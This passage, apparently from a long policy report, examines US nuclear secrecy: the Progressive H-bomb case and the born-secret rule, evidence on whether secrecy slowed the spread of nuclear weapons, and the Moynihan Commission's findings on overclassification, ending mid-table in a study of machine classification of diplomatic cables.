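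In September 1980 the parties agreed to release about 95 percent of the secret court papers, and the government said it would not prosecute anyone. The magazine had spent about $250,000 on its defense. Warren declined to award it any costs or to remove his orders from the record.

### What the case settles

The case settles very little law. A preliminary injunction requires only that the government be reasonably likely to win, and a trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges. Parker's (2009) encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says the opinion still provides precedent for later decisions on classification. A future judge could find it persuasive, but the House committee called the opinion's value as precedent unclear.

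Warren never expressly discussed the born-secret idea. He found that the Act was neither too vague nor too broad "as applied to this case", which suggests he accepted the idea without defending it. He added that the expected harm would have justified an injunction even without a statute. No higher court has decided whether Congress meant Restricted Data to include private work, or whether the Constitution would allow it. It is also unclear whether a statute like the Atomic Energy Act lets the government block publication with weaker proof than Brennan and Stewart demanded.

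It is also unclear when a secret has become so widely known that the law can no longer protect it. In 1975, in *Alfred A. Knopf v. Colby*, a federal appeals court held that a leak alone does not make classified information public. The court conceded that some facts might be so widely circulated and believed that official confirmation would add nothing, but it did not say how a judge would recognize them. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer who represented the press, told the House subcommittee investigating the case that Congress should exempt anything the public already knows, whatever the source. He thought it was senseless to try to make published material secret again.

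### Did the lawsuit confirm the secret?

The lawsuit required weapons experts to confirm what an outsider had written about weapon design, which the Department of Energy normally forbids. The government had to establish that the article was accurate in order to show that it was dangerous. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, swore in a public affidavit that the article was correct in its general principles. Jack Rosengren, a consultant to the Department of Energy, swore that it went far beyond any other publication.

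Several scientists at the Livermore and Argonne laboratories told the House subcommittee that these statements should have been secret. Their objection is persuasive, because before the suit even knowledgeable readers such as DeVolpi and colleagues, who had studied the article's draft, could not tell how closely it matched a real weapon. The government's affidavits revealed this to every foreign reader. The *Knopf* decision had depended on the same point, that people discount reports from uncertain sources but believe an official who is in a position to know.

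Duane Sewell, the department's assistant secretary for defense programs, answered that his department and the Justice Department had reviewed Rosengren's affidavit and determined that it was unclassified. That explains why the lawyers were allowed to file it, but does not address what readers could learn from it. A better answer would have been that the department should have filed those affidavits under seal, as it did many others. Sealing them would have hidden the experts' detailed assessments but not the lawsuit, which by itself revealed that officials took the article seriously.

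The suit also provoked further disclosure. Hansen wrote his letter because he thought the government was treating Morland unfairly, and the letter finally made the information public. The government might have done better not to sue, since an article full of errors in a magazine with about 40,000 subscribers and buyers might have attracted little notice. But if officials never sue, only the threat of prosecution can stop people who really do discover something dangerous from publishing it.

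### What the House committee found

The House Committee on Government Operations reached no formal verdict on the case or on Restricted Data, but it concluded that the department could neither penalize private citizens for having Restricted Data nor require them to submit it for clearance. This gap in the law meant the department could act only if it happened to hear about a manuscript in time, as it did with Morland's because Rathjens and the editors sent it in. Department witnesses called reviewing private researchers' work before publication a particularly complex problem.

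The department told the committee that the law had worked, since judges had issued orders in both cases. It blamed the orders' failure on "unfortunate factual developments". McCloskey, the committee member who had accused the government of intimidating scientists, replied that the law had not suppressed anything. He asked Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, whether the threat of using the law was a more important weapon than the law itself. Fygi said that this "may very well be true" but denied that it was deliberate policy.

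The committee also documented complaints that the department used classification against its critics. In April 1979 four Argonne scientists wrote to Senator John Glenn asking Congress to investigate whether the government had released secrets in its own court papers. The department classified the letter. It declassified it eleven months later, the day before the subcommittee's hearing on the case, although national publications had already printed the letter in full. The timing looks bad but does not prove a political motive. The letter discussed which official statements gave away secrets, so it could itself have pointed readers to them.

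The committee warned that if the Justice Department chose not to prosecute anybody, the Energy Department might be left with a "virtually unenforceable" Act. The government made that choice in September 1980. The warning fairly described the government's position toward outsiders, but it was too sweeping because the Act still governed thousands of employees and contractors who had accepted its rules. McCloskey wanted Congress to clarify the law. Representative Bob Wilson, the senior Republican on the Armed Services Committee, thought the existing law was adequate and blamed the FBI and the Justice Department for failing to enforce it.

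### Two students and a laser company

Before Morland, John Aristotle Phillips had shown how much an amateur could find out. In 1976, as an undergraduate at Princeton University, he wrote a paper on the design of an atomic bomb using publicly available documents. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised him, on the understanding that Dyson would not supply any secret information, and gave the paper an A. Newspapers called Phillips the "A-Bomb Kid", and he reported that an official from Pakistan's embassy had asked him for a copy. Popular accounts often say that the government seized and classified the paper. The government never prosecuted him, and no court considered whether he had a right to publish it.

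The official record is clearer in the case of Dmitri Rotow, a Harvard student. According to McCloskey's statement in the House report, Rotow found a weapons document in the public library at Los Alamos in 1978 and wrote a paper about it, which the department then classified. He returned a year later to do research for the American Civil Liberties Union and copied another document that had been declassified by mistake. Rotow's discoveries are weaker evidence of amateurs' ingenuity than Morland's article is, because the government itself had put the documents on the library's shelves.

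The government had more success with SILEX, a privately developed laser process that it declared Restricted Data in 2001. Silex Systems, an Australian company, had developed it and licensed it in 1996 to USEC, an American company that enriched uranium for power stations. The United States and Australia had signed an agreement on how to share and protect the technology. Silex wanted to sell its process to the American nuclear industry, so it had a commercial reason to accept American secrecy rules. The government had no comparable incentive to offer Morland and his editors, who wanted to publish.

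## Did atomic secrecy slow the spread of nuclear weapons?

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that the world could have 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s (National Security Archive, 2025). More than sixty years later, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that a terrorist group has ever had one. Secrecy probably explains part of this, because it seems to have delayed some countries by a few years. But there is little evidence that it stopped any country determined to build a bomb, and even less that the born-secret rule achieved anything ordinary classification could not have.

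*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal paper that treats the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for controlling AI research, suggests that the Act may have succeeded indirectly, because few states have nuclear weapons and no non-state weapon has been widely publicized. That inference is weak by itself, since a government needs much more than information to build a bomb. The case for secrecy is stronger where someone lost time because they lacked a particular fact.

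### The graphite measurement

The best-known example is physicists' self-censorship before the United States entered the Second World War. Their first attempt, in early 1939, failed. Leo Szilard and his friends proposed that physicists in the democracies still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange the manuscripts privately.

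Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, reports that Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" to a proposed pact not to publish. He later agreed to follow the majority of his colleagues, and two prominent British physicists promised their support. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. They doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, and feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group backed it.

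By the time American physicists set up a working review system in June 1940, journals had already printed much of the basic science, including the fact that a splitting uranium nucleus releases two or three neutrons. In Quist's judgment, the most important finding the physicists still managed to withhold was that graphite, a form of carbon, would work as a moderator in a reactor that runs on natural uranium, as measurements at Columbia had shown. A moderator slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. German scientists made similar measurements, concluded that graphite would not work, and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist suggests that the German program might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American results.

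Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute the usual version of this story, in which Germany rejected graphite because the physicist Walther Bothe bungled an experiment in January 1941. They recalculated his results with modern data and found that his figure for his graphite sample was about 20 percent too high, mainly because he used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. Fermi had used the same value. The larger problem was that the German graphite contained boron, which readily absorbs neutrons. By the recalculated figures, its impurities were equivalent to almost twice as much boron as in the least pure graphite that Fermi's group considered, and nearly five times as much as in the best. American manufacturers could make graphite from unusually pure petroleum coke, but German imports of American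 coke had stopped in January 1940.

This makes the benefit of secrecy smaller and less certain, but does not eliminate it. Bothe thought that carbon itself absorbed too many neutrons. A published American measurement would have contradicted him and given the Germans a reason to look for purer graphite. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron contamination several months later without American help, and the program still abandoned graphite in February 1942. Germany may have lacked the materials to use the American result even if it had been published.

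### Soviet spies and the Smyth Report

Informants inside the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union secrets that the project kept from most of the American government. The Soviets tested their first bomb in 1949, several years earlier than American experts had expected. The Department of Energy's *Classification Policy Study* (1992), which a contractor wrote for the department's classification office after more than 200 interviews, cites an estimate that espionage saved the Soviet program at least two years.

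The estimate that spying saved the Soviet bomb program two years is evidence that the secrets were valuable, although it is usually cited against secrecy because the system failed against the country it mattered most to keep out. Spies could save that much time only by stealing information that would have taken the Soviets two years to work out. If the estimate is right, better security might have delayed the Soviet bomb until 1951 or later.

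The United States also released a good deal of information on purpose. On August 11, 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official account of the project by Smyth, one of its physicists, which became known as the Smyth Report. The bombings had already revealed the most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb worked.

Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* sets out the rules for what Smyth could include in his report. Each item had to help readers understand the project or help American scientists in their work. Competent scientists also had to know it already or be able to deduce it. Finally, it had to either have no real bearing on making bombs or be discoverable within a year by fifteen scientists in a well-equipped college laboratory. The report did not explain how to build a bomb.

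Under the rule about the college laboratory, the government was willing to release facts that a rival could discover with less than about fifteen person-years of work, and it withheld those that would take more. It judged each fact separately, but the report as a whole showed which lines of research had succeeded. Smyth wrote that by June 1940 the Columbia group had settled on graphite and uranium as the most promising combination, and that Fermi, Szilard and a colleague had improved their measurements of carbon that spring. Foreign governments could therefore learn from a published book what the physicists had withheld five years earlier. No one knows how much time this saved anyone, and it can't be inferred from the Soviet test of 1949, because Soviet spies had also supplied information.

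Some of the project's scientists doubted that secrecy could last. In November 1945 a committee that included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence advised the army that concealing scientific information could not help national security in the long term. The committee accepted that there were probably good reasons for tight control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought it would leave the country disastrously weaker perhaps twenty years later. The Atomic Energy Act became law in August 1946. Later that month four senior reviewers went further than the committee and wrote that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information".

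### How later programs got the bomb

After the war the United States tried to keep its weapon designs from friends as well as enemies, so the progress of later programs gives some idea of how much its secrets were worth. The Department of Energy's study lists these dates:

| Country | First atomic bomb test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
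| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 6 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |

Few of these programs started from nothing. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. China reportedly received Soviet help with producing nuclear material and designing weapons, and later appears to have helped Pakistan. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. Between 1955 and 1965, Israeli scientists studied plutonium processing at American facilities. American classification could do little to stop other governments from sharing what they knew, and it could not keep foreign scientists from learning what the United States itself taught them.

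France provides the best evidence that secrecy worked. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a scientist in the French program, wrote that the idea *The Progressive* published in 1979 would have saved his country several years in the 1960s. His claim is unusually specific, but it is one participant's judgment. China went from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb in about three years without the published explanation, so French priorities and resources may account for some of France's delay.

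Iraq shows how releasing information can help a later program. In the 1950s the United States declassified an old, inefficient machine for enriching uranium, partly because nobody expected another country to use it. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors discovered that Iraq had been using such machines. The Department of Energy's study concluded that obsolete secrets can still be dangerous. But Denmark had also built one of the machines and described it at an open conference, so American secrecy alone would not have hidden the idea.

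The study argues that Iraq could have had working weapons before the war if it had obtained enough classified information early enough, for example on centrifuges. It also says that Iraq's progress was "largely independent of U.S. classification policy". Both claims can be true, because a country may get far on open information and still move more slowly than it would with the secrets.

### The Nth Country Experiment

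In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested whether anyone could design a bomb without secret information. The laboratory called the test the "Nth Country Experiment", after analysts' term for the next unknown country to acquire the bomb.

In the spring of 1964 Livermore gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use only published sources and had to avoid any contact with classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that its members' reactions would not reveal whether they were on the right track. They still needed security clearances, because whatever they designed would be born secret.

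They finished the final draft of their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the laboratory's account, later told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima.

The result is strong evidence that by the mid-1960s a capable government could have designed a basic atomic bomb without secret design information. It is much weaker evidence about 1945, because Dobson and his colleagues knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of research published since the war, including reactor work that the government had made public in the 1950s. They also had access to Livermore's computers. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

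Nobody built the designers' bomb. Frank thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some of the knowledge a country needed, because people learn the rest by doing the work. If he was right, much of what makes a weapon hard to build was never written down, so classifying documents can't protect it and doesn't need to. The designers thought a hydrogen bomb was different, because they saw no way to produce a credible design without a test. That fits Goldschmidt's view that secrecy delayed France by years at the more advanced stage.

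The National Security Archive reports that government reviewers still withhold the experiment's main conclusions and its list of published sources. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the design came from material the government had once classified.

### How long do technical secrets last?

The Defense Science Board (1970), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a task force report on secrecy. The physicist Frederick Seitz chaired the task force, and its members included Edward Teller, one of the main designers of the hydrogen bomb. They had worked with military secrets for decades and had no general objection to weapons research.

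The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised the Pentagon not to count on keeping vital information secret for more than one year. Others would discover it independently, steal it or hear about it from someone who talked. The task force thought the government could reduce the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent, partly by setting time limits on classification, and then guard the remainder more strictly. It thought research should generally be open, and that secrecy was most useful close to production, for detailed drawings and manufacturing methods, while a new weapon was still under development.

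Some members thought the country would gain more in the long run from complete openness, but the group agreed that this was impractical. The group also listed things that governments have good reason to hide, such as operational plans, intelligence sources and the weaknesses of weapons already in service.

Later writers often treat the one-year and five-year figures as more precise than they are. The task force offered them as guesses and did not derive them from a sample of secrets. It was also considering defense technology in general. Its nuclear evidence was mainly that the Soviet Union quickly learned about the wartime project and that Britain and China soon developed hydrogen weapons. It did not discuss France's slower progress.

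The figures also describe only how soon a capable enemy learns a secret. The task force wrote that barriers to information work far better against "restrained friends or against incompetents", and that neither group is a serious threat. This was sensible advice about competing with the Soviet Union, but it is less convincing about the spread of nuclear weapons, where the worry is that a small country or a terrorist group with modest skills will acquire one. Keeping a secret that the Soviet Union learned within a year may still hinder such a group for decades.

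### Material, machinery and political choice

The main rival explanation for the slow spread of nuclear weapons is the scarcity of fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Information can be copied easily, but a country has to make fissile material in large plants or get it from someone who has. Three young physicists produced the design in the Livermore experiment. A typical estimate for the plants to make the material was $60 million in the money of the time, plus about $10 million a year and a staff of several hundred. The Department of Energy's study concluded that for a first, basic weapon, nuclear material and certain manufactured goods were "probably the controlling factors".

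But secrecy helps keep fissile material scarce. The Atomic Energy Act protects methods of enriching uranium, and a country that cannot learn them will find it harder to make its own material. The history of reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, supports this. The United States declassified the technology in the 1950s to encourage civilian nuclear power, and India later used it to obtain the plutonium for its 1974 test.

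Pakistan's program shows the separate effects of information and industrial capacity more clearly than most cases. A. Q. Khan had worked on a European project to enrich uranium with centrifuges, so Pakistan had inside knowledge of the technology. It still had trouble obtaining parts, and Khan complained that the embargo extended to rubber O-rings and magnets. The department's study cites an estimate that export controls delayed the program by at least five years. If that is roughly right, denying a country equipment can delay it by years even after it has the secret. The study concludes that export controls may do more than classification to delay a country's first bomb.

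Canada, Germany and Japan had the technical ability and the material to build nuclear weapons but decided against it, so neither secrecy nor scarcity explains why they have none. According to the study, such political decisions are the primary reason that nuclear weapons have not spread faster. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, or safeguards, of their nuclear material. The treaty's effect is hard to measure because governments that did not want a bomb had less reason to refuse it. Some countries have also broken their promises, including India, which had pledged not to put its Canadian-supplied reactor to military use, and Iraq, which pursued a bomb while it belonged to the treaty.

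No terrorist group is known to have built a nuclear weapon. Either a lack of material or a lack of knowledge could explain this, since a group without state backing has no enrichment plant and probably few weapons specialists. Secrecy may matter more for terrorists than for governments, because a small group cannot easily run a research program for years. Selden, looking back on the Livermore experiment, thought a terrorist group could succeed if it had real technical skill and a lot of resources.

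No one can calculate secrecy's share of the total delay from the available estimates, because they are judgments by officials and participants about different countries at different stages, and each country faced several obstacles at once. The study therefore defends secrecy only modestly, arguing that classification cannot prevent the spread of nuclear weapons but can allow more time for diplomacy. It adds that even a short delay might be crucial, as it could have been if Iraq had been about to finish several bombs when the Gulf War began.

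### Did the born-secret rule add anything?

The most impressive examples of nuclear secrecy did not depend on the born-secret law. Physicists withheld their results voluntarily in 1940, and the army ran the Manhattan Project under military regulations. After 1946, government laboratories and contractors produced nearly all American weapons information, which officials could have classified under the ordinary rules. The law therefore mostly adds secrecy for private research, discoveries whose importance nobody has yet recognized, and old information that would otherwise have become public automatically.

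The Department of Energy's study found that the government had successfully controlled several private inventions for separating isotopes. But the government rarely used its power over private research, and one argument the study listed for abolishing that power was that any deterrent effect was "probably minimal, if not illusory". The study suggested limiting Restricted Data to information that the government owns or controls.

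It was more favorable to the rule's use inside the government, arguing that automatic secrecy often protects a technology better in its early stages, before anyone understands its possible uses. The great majority of the people interviewed agreed, though many worked within the system. The argument is plausible but hard to test from outside, because a discovery that the rule successfully protected would still be secret.

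The rule's permanence has a clearer benefit. Iraq's use of an obsolete enrichment method shows that information can stay dangerous long after American engineers lose interest in it. Ordinary classification can also last for decades, but only if someone claims an exemption.

In one respect, the Act protected new discoveries less well than the ordinary classification system. The department's lawyers traditionally held that once the government had declassified a whole field without reservations, it could not classify later discoveries in that field, even under the ordinary system. Reprocessing was such a field. The study warned in 1992 that if someone found a much cheaper and easier way to extract plutonium from used fuel, the government would have no power to classify it.

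## How much did the Moynihan Commission and other reviews find to be overclassified?

The Moynihan Commission, which reported in 1997, concluded that the US government classified too much but declined to say how much. Other estimates of the needlessly classified share run from 1.5 percent to about 90 percent. The estimators were often counting different things, so this range overstates their disagreement.

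*Rethinking Classification*, the Moynihan Commission report's chapter on how officials create secrets, shows that the Energy Department's nuclear information made up only about 3 percent of classification activity from 1990 to 1995. The Defense Department produced 53 percent and the CIA 30 percent.

### Forty years of complaints

Official reviewers had been complaining about overclassification since the 1950s. In 1956 the secretary of defense, worried about leaks, asked a committee under Charles Coolidge, a former assistant secretary, how to prevent them. The Coolidge Committee treated overclassification and leaks as the system's two major shortcomings. According to the Moynihan Commission's *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, the committee thought the system "sound in concept" but found that overclassification had reached "serious proportions", partly because the Defense Department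 did not punish it.

The Wright Commission of 1957, which Congress created, warned that overclassification endangered the country by slowing science. It also proposed making it a crime for anyone, including journalists, to knowingly disclose classified information. Its proposals were not adopted.

Later reviewers disagreed mainly about the remedy. Stilwell's Pentagon commission of 1985 blamed officials for carrying out sound policies badly. The Joint Security Commission, appointed by the Defense Department and the CIA, blamed the system. In *Classification Management*, a chapter of its 1994 report, it wrote that the system "has grown out of control". It proposed replacing the three classification levels with one level with two degrees of physical protection. The Moynihan Commission later found no evidence that changing the number of levels would reduce the amount of classification.

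The Moynihan Commission's summary of six earlier reviews includes only one estimate of how much secrecy was unnecessary, the Defense Science Board's guess of 90 percent for technical information. The complaint about overclassification is hard to dismiss when so many insiders share it, but their agreement does not show how much was overclassified.

### What the Commission did

Congress created the Moynihan Commission, formally the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, in 1994. It was the second inquiry into government secrecy that Congress had ordered by law, after the Wright Commission. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York, chaired it, and Larry Combest, a Republican representative from Texas, was vice chairman. *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) lists ten other members, including the conservative senator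 Jesse Helms, the political scientist Samuel Huntington, and John Deutch, who directed the CIA during much of the inquiry.

The Moynihan Commission's members made their recommendations unanimously, according to Blanton (2016), the director of the National Security Archive, who told Congress what had become of them. A head of the CIA was among those who signed, which makes the commission's complaint about overclassification more credible.

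The Moynihan Commission studied how agencies create, protect and release secrets. It left out covert action, the intelligence budget, and most effects of secrecy rules on private companies, including invention secrecy and export controls. It therefore says little about private authors such as Morland, whose ideas the government considers born secret.

The Moynihan Commission's staff interviewed officials, sent questionnaires to agencies and examined some classified documents. The commission's members also held public discussions. According to its list of meetings, the speakers at one in May 1996 included Blanton and DeVolpi, the Argonne scientist who had supported *The Progressive* in court.

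Some of the secrets the Moynihan Commission came across were absurd. One intelligence agency had classified a memo about a "family day", when employees' relatives could visit, because the person who signed it worked under cover. Omitting the name would have solved the problem. Another memo, the agenda for a meeting with the Commission, was classified entirely because of one word. When the staff asked why certain briefing slides were classified, one official answered, "This is just the way we prepare our materials." These examples illustrate careless habits, but the Commission did not draw a random sample, so they can't show how common such mistakes were.

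The Commission found that earlier reforms had focused on too few people. By 1995 fewer than 5,400 officials were authorized to make original classification decisions, down from almost 60,000 in the early 1970s. But about three million government and industry employees could classify derivatively, and they accounted for 94 percent of classification actions. Most had little or no formal training, and some did not realize they were classifying anything.

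Some officials admitted classifying information that did not qualify because they did not trust other agencies to protect it if it was unclassified. Agencies used at least 52 markings for sensitive but unclassified information, with no common rules for handling it. These officials may have had good reasons for wanting the information protected, and classification was the only dependable way to protect it.

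### Secrecy as a form of regulation

The Commission's most distinctive idea was that secrecy is a form of government regulation. In his *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan argued that the government has to publish ordinary regulations because they concern how citizens must behave, but when it uses secrecy to regulate what citizens may know, it does not tell them what it is withholding.

Congress made ordinary regulation more accountable through a 1935 law that required the government to publish its rules in the *Federal Register* and a 1946 law that gave citizens a way to challenge them in court. Classification had no comparable check. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 provided a partial one, but people have to suspect that a record exists before they can request it.

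If secrecy is a form of regulation, then declassification is a kind of deregulation, Congress should set secrecy's limits by law, and officials should weigh its drawbacks against its benefits.

By the government's count, officials designated information Top Secret about 396,000 times in 1995. Moynihan also asked whether there could really be some 400,000 new secrets that would each cause "exceptionally grave damage" if disclosed. The question is effective but slightly unfair, because about 94 percent of those designations were derivative, and many documents can repeat the same secret.

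### Are fewer secrets better kept?

The Moynihan Commission's *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* argues that the government would protect its most important secrets better if it kept fewer secrets overall.

Employees who regularly see trivial documents stamped Secret learn to take the stamp less seriously. Justice Potter Stewart made this point in the Pentagon Papers case, writing that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". Overclassification also spreads guards, safes and background checks over material that doesn't need them. Blanton complained of "low fences around vast prairies" where the government needed high fences around a few small plots. Because employees need clearances to read even routine documents, agencies also have to clear more people, any of whom might leak.

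The argument is plausible, but the Commission supported it mainly with officials' impressions and did not compare agencies to see whether those that classified less also lost fewer secrets. The argument also explains some losses better than others. An official who leaks to win a policy dispute may do so partly because the system has lost credibility. But Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold Moscow the identities of American sources. Everyone agreed that those identities should be secret, and he could have sold them even if the government had classified far less.

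### The proposed law

Most American secrecy rested on executive orders, and the Commission wanted Congress to pass a short statute that would bind every president. Officials could classify information only if they had a "demonstrable need" to protect it for national security, and they would have to weigh that need against the public benefit of disclosure. If there was significant doubt, the information would not be classified. The president would still decide which categories of information were eligible, and agencies could not use the statute as a reason to withhold anything from Congress.

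The Commission also suggested narrower categories. Under the existing order, officials could consider classifying any information about foreign relations. The Commission would have limited this to information whose disclosure would impair foreign policy. It admitted that someone determined to classify a document would get around such a test, but thought the test might make others think before classifying.

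Under the statute, secrecy would end after ten years unless the agency certified, based on a current risk assessment, that the particular information still needed protection. After 30 years, the information would become public unless the agency showed that release would demonstrably harm a person or an ongoing government activity.

Reagan's 1982 classification order let officials omit a declassification date and write that the originating agency would decide later. By 1992, according to the Moynihan Commission's *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access*, 95 percent of newly classified documents carried this marking. Even documents that deserved secrecy at first therefore had no declassification date. When the Commission reported, the government held more than 1.5 billion pages of classified records over 25 years old.

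To reduce this backlog, the Commission proposed a National Declassification Center at the National Archives. The center would release old records under guidance from the agencies that created them, so each agency would not have to run its own process. Agencies would still decide what to declassify and could withhold highly sensitive files from the center. The Commission also wanted a single office, independent of the agencies that classify, to make policy and check compliance.

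### What it said about nuclear secrets

The Commission left the born-secret rule in place. It noted that the Atomic Energy Act governed 80 to 90 percent of the Energy Department's classification decisions, and that no independent office supervised them because ISOO had authority only over secrets created under executive orders. The department had also obtained a waiver from the automatic declassification that Bill Clinton ordered in 1995, because the Act covered most of its records.

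Three studies commissioned by the department had recommended abolishing Formerly Restricted Data, the category for nuclear information of mainly military use. One also recommended that the Commission consider whether the country still needed two parallel classification systems. The Commission replied only that meaningful change would require Congress to act. Moynihan went slightly further in his foreword, citing "Born Classified" material as an example of treating secrecy as the starting point, which he hoped the government would stop doing.

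The Atomic Energy Act is an awkward precedent for the Commission's main proposal, a statute governing classification. The Commission blamed overclassification partly on the lack of a statute, but nuclear information had been under one for half a century. The Act makes secrecy the default and requires officials to justify release. A law restrains officials only if it requires them to justify secrecy, as the Commission's draft would have done.

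### Combest's reservations

Combest, in *Protecting National Security Secrets in a “Culture of Openness”*, agreed that the government classified too much and kept it secret too long. He called the recommendations "basically sound" but worried that the report leaned too far toward openness. If the system had to lean one way, he wrote, "it should err on the side of secrecy". This position is hard to reconcile with the proposed statute, which would have left information unclassified in cases of significant doubt.

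He worried mainly about the hasty release of old records in bulk. An American reviewer might see nothing sensitive in any single file, but a foreign intelligence service could read thousands together and work out how American spies operated or who had helped them. In the *Progressive* case, the government had made a similar argument about combining public facts. The argument is more convincing for old records because the government owns the files and can release them in stages.

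Combest preferred to review records of historical or policy importance first, which would cost less than reviewing everything. But outsiders can't easily request an important file they don't know exists, so the choice of records would depend heavily on the agencies.

He accepted that secrecy is a form of regulation but pointed out that some regulation is necessary. He also doubted that a statute could achieve much. Congress might weaken the proposal until it changed nothing, and an ineffective law would give the false impression that someone had dealt with the problem.

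### What became of the proposals

Congress never passed the proposed statute. The Commission's congressional members introduced a version of it, the Government Secrecy Act, which Relyea said had bipartisan support in both chambers. In 2016 Blanton was still urging Congress to write such a law. He reported that the CIA's director had never issued the directive the Commission wanted on "sources and methods", the phrase agencies use to justify withholding almost anything related to intelligence.

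Obama's 2009 order adopted some of the Commission's smaller ideas. It requires people who classify derivatively to identify themselves and receive training, and it established a National Declassification Center, twelve years after the Commission proposed one. Blanton complained that the center has little power over the agencies, and that one classified word can still keep a document closed and send it back for another review. The Commission had created this weakness by leaving the agencies in control. Blanton suggested that it did so because Deutch wanted it to.

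The Public Interest Declassification Board has continued the official reviews. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) cite the board's 2012 report in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* to support their view that current declassification methods cannot cope with the volume of electronic records. Blanton found the board's recommendations useful, but the board can only advise.

### Estimates from 1.5 to 90 percent

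The Commission thought that trying to measure overclassification precisely might be futile and would probably not help explain it. Its chapter on classification still includes most of the estimates below. Senator John Kerry's estimate is in Moynihan's foreword, and Blanton's testimony includes one by Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the September 11 attacks.

| Who | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
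| Defense Science Board task force, 1970 | The government could stop classifying perhaps 90% of the technical information it kept secret | Members' judgment |
| Steven Garfinkel, ISOO's director, 1982 | About 5% of documents clearly did not merit classification | Documents his office had reviewed |
| Staff of two House subcommittees, 1985 | Roughly 90% would not qualify under a new system they proposed | Preliminary staff study |
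| Rodney McDaniel, former National Security Council official, published in 1991 | Only 10% of classification was for "legitimate protection of secrets" | Personal impression |
| ISOO, 1992 | 1.5% of documents should have been unclassified, and another 1.7% were questionable | Review of nearly 11,000 documents |
| John Kerry, 1993 | At most a couple of hundred pages, in thousands of documents, still mattered | Files on missing American soldiers |
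| Garfinkel, 1996 | 5 to 10% "at most" | Interview with the Commission's staff |
| Thomas Kean, 2004 | Three quarters of what he read should have been unclassified | Files on the September 11 attacks |

The low estimates of overclassification come from the office that supervised the classification system, and most of the high ones come from people who used or studied it. The Defense Department's inspector general was also favorable in 1995, calling the department's classification process "fundamentally sound".

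ISOO's 1992 review is the only estimate in the table that comes with a count of documents examined, so it deserves more weight than the impressions. But ISOO was checking whether agencies followed Reagan's executive order, which was easy to comply with because its categories were broad and it required officials to classify eligible information. The House staff were asking how much would stay secret under stricter rules. A document properly classified under Reagan's order could fail those rules, so ISOO's 1.5 percent and the staff's 90 percent could both be right.

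The estimators also judged documents at different times. Kerry asked whether old files had any "current classification importance", and the answer is weak evidence of whether officials were right to classify them originally. He also compared pages with documents, so nobody can turn his remark into a percentage. Kean read his files after the attacks, when it was easier to see which information should have circulated more widely.

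Both sides had a stake in the answer. Garfinkel was estimating the failure rate of a system he oversaw, and when he was interviewed in 1996, ISOO had not inspected any agency's classified documents on site since 1994. Blanton has spent his career trying to get records released. He told Congress that the Commission had treated McDaniel's 90 percent "with far more credence" than the low estimates, but in its chapter the Commission lists it with the others, then warns against such figures.

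The government recorded about 3.6 million classification actions in 1995. About 54,000 of them would have been unnecessary if the rate of overclassification were 1.5 percent, and more than 3.2 million if it were 90 percent.

Appeals also provide evidence of overclassification. Clinton's 1995 order set up an interagency panel to hear appeals against refusals to declassify, and Blanton reported that it had overruled agencies more than 70 percent of the time. Its members could read the documents they ruled on. But the panel had handled only a few hundred appeals, all for documents that someone kept seeking after a refusal, so its reversal rate can't be applied to everything the government holds.

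Even an experienced reviewer may judge the same document differently on different days. Blanton described a White House email to Colin Powell, then deputy national security adviser, that survived in two copies. A reviewer blacked out part of the middle of one copy. A little over a week later, the same person blacked out the top and bottom of the other and released the middle. He later explained that different stories had been in the news each time. If reviewers are often this inconsistent, the result of any audit depends partly on who conducts it and when.

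### A million diplomatic cables

Souza and colleagues studied a much larger body of evidence: 981,083 State Department cables from 1973 to 1978, sent mostly between Washington and its embassies. They trained a program to use each cable's text, subject, keywords, sender, recipient and responsible office to predict how officials had marked it, then tested the program on cables left out of the training.

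Officials had marked the cables Secret, Confidential, Limited Official Use or Unclassified. Limited Official Use was a vague label for sensitive information and had no definition comparable to those of the classified levels. The program's performance depended on how the researchers treated it:

| What the program had to find | Share it found | Share of flagged cables that were wrong |
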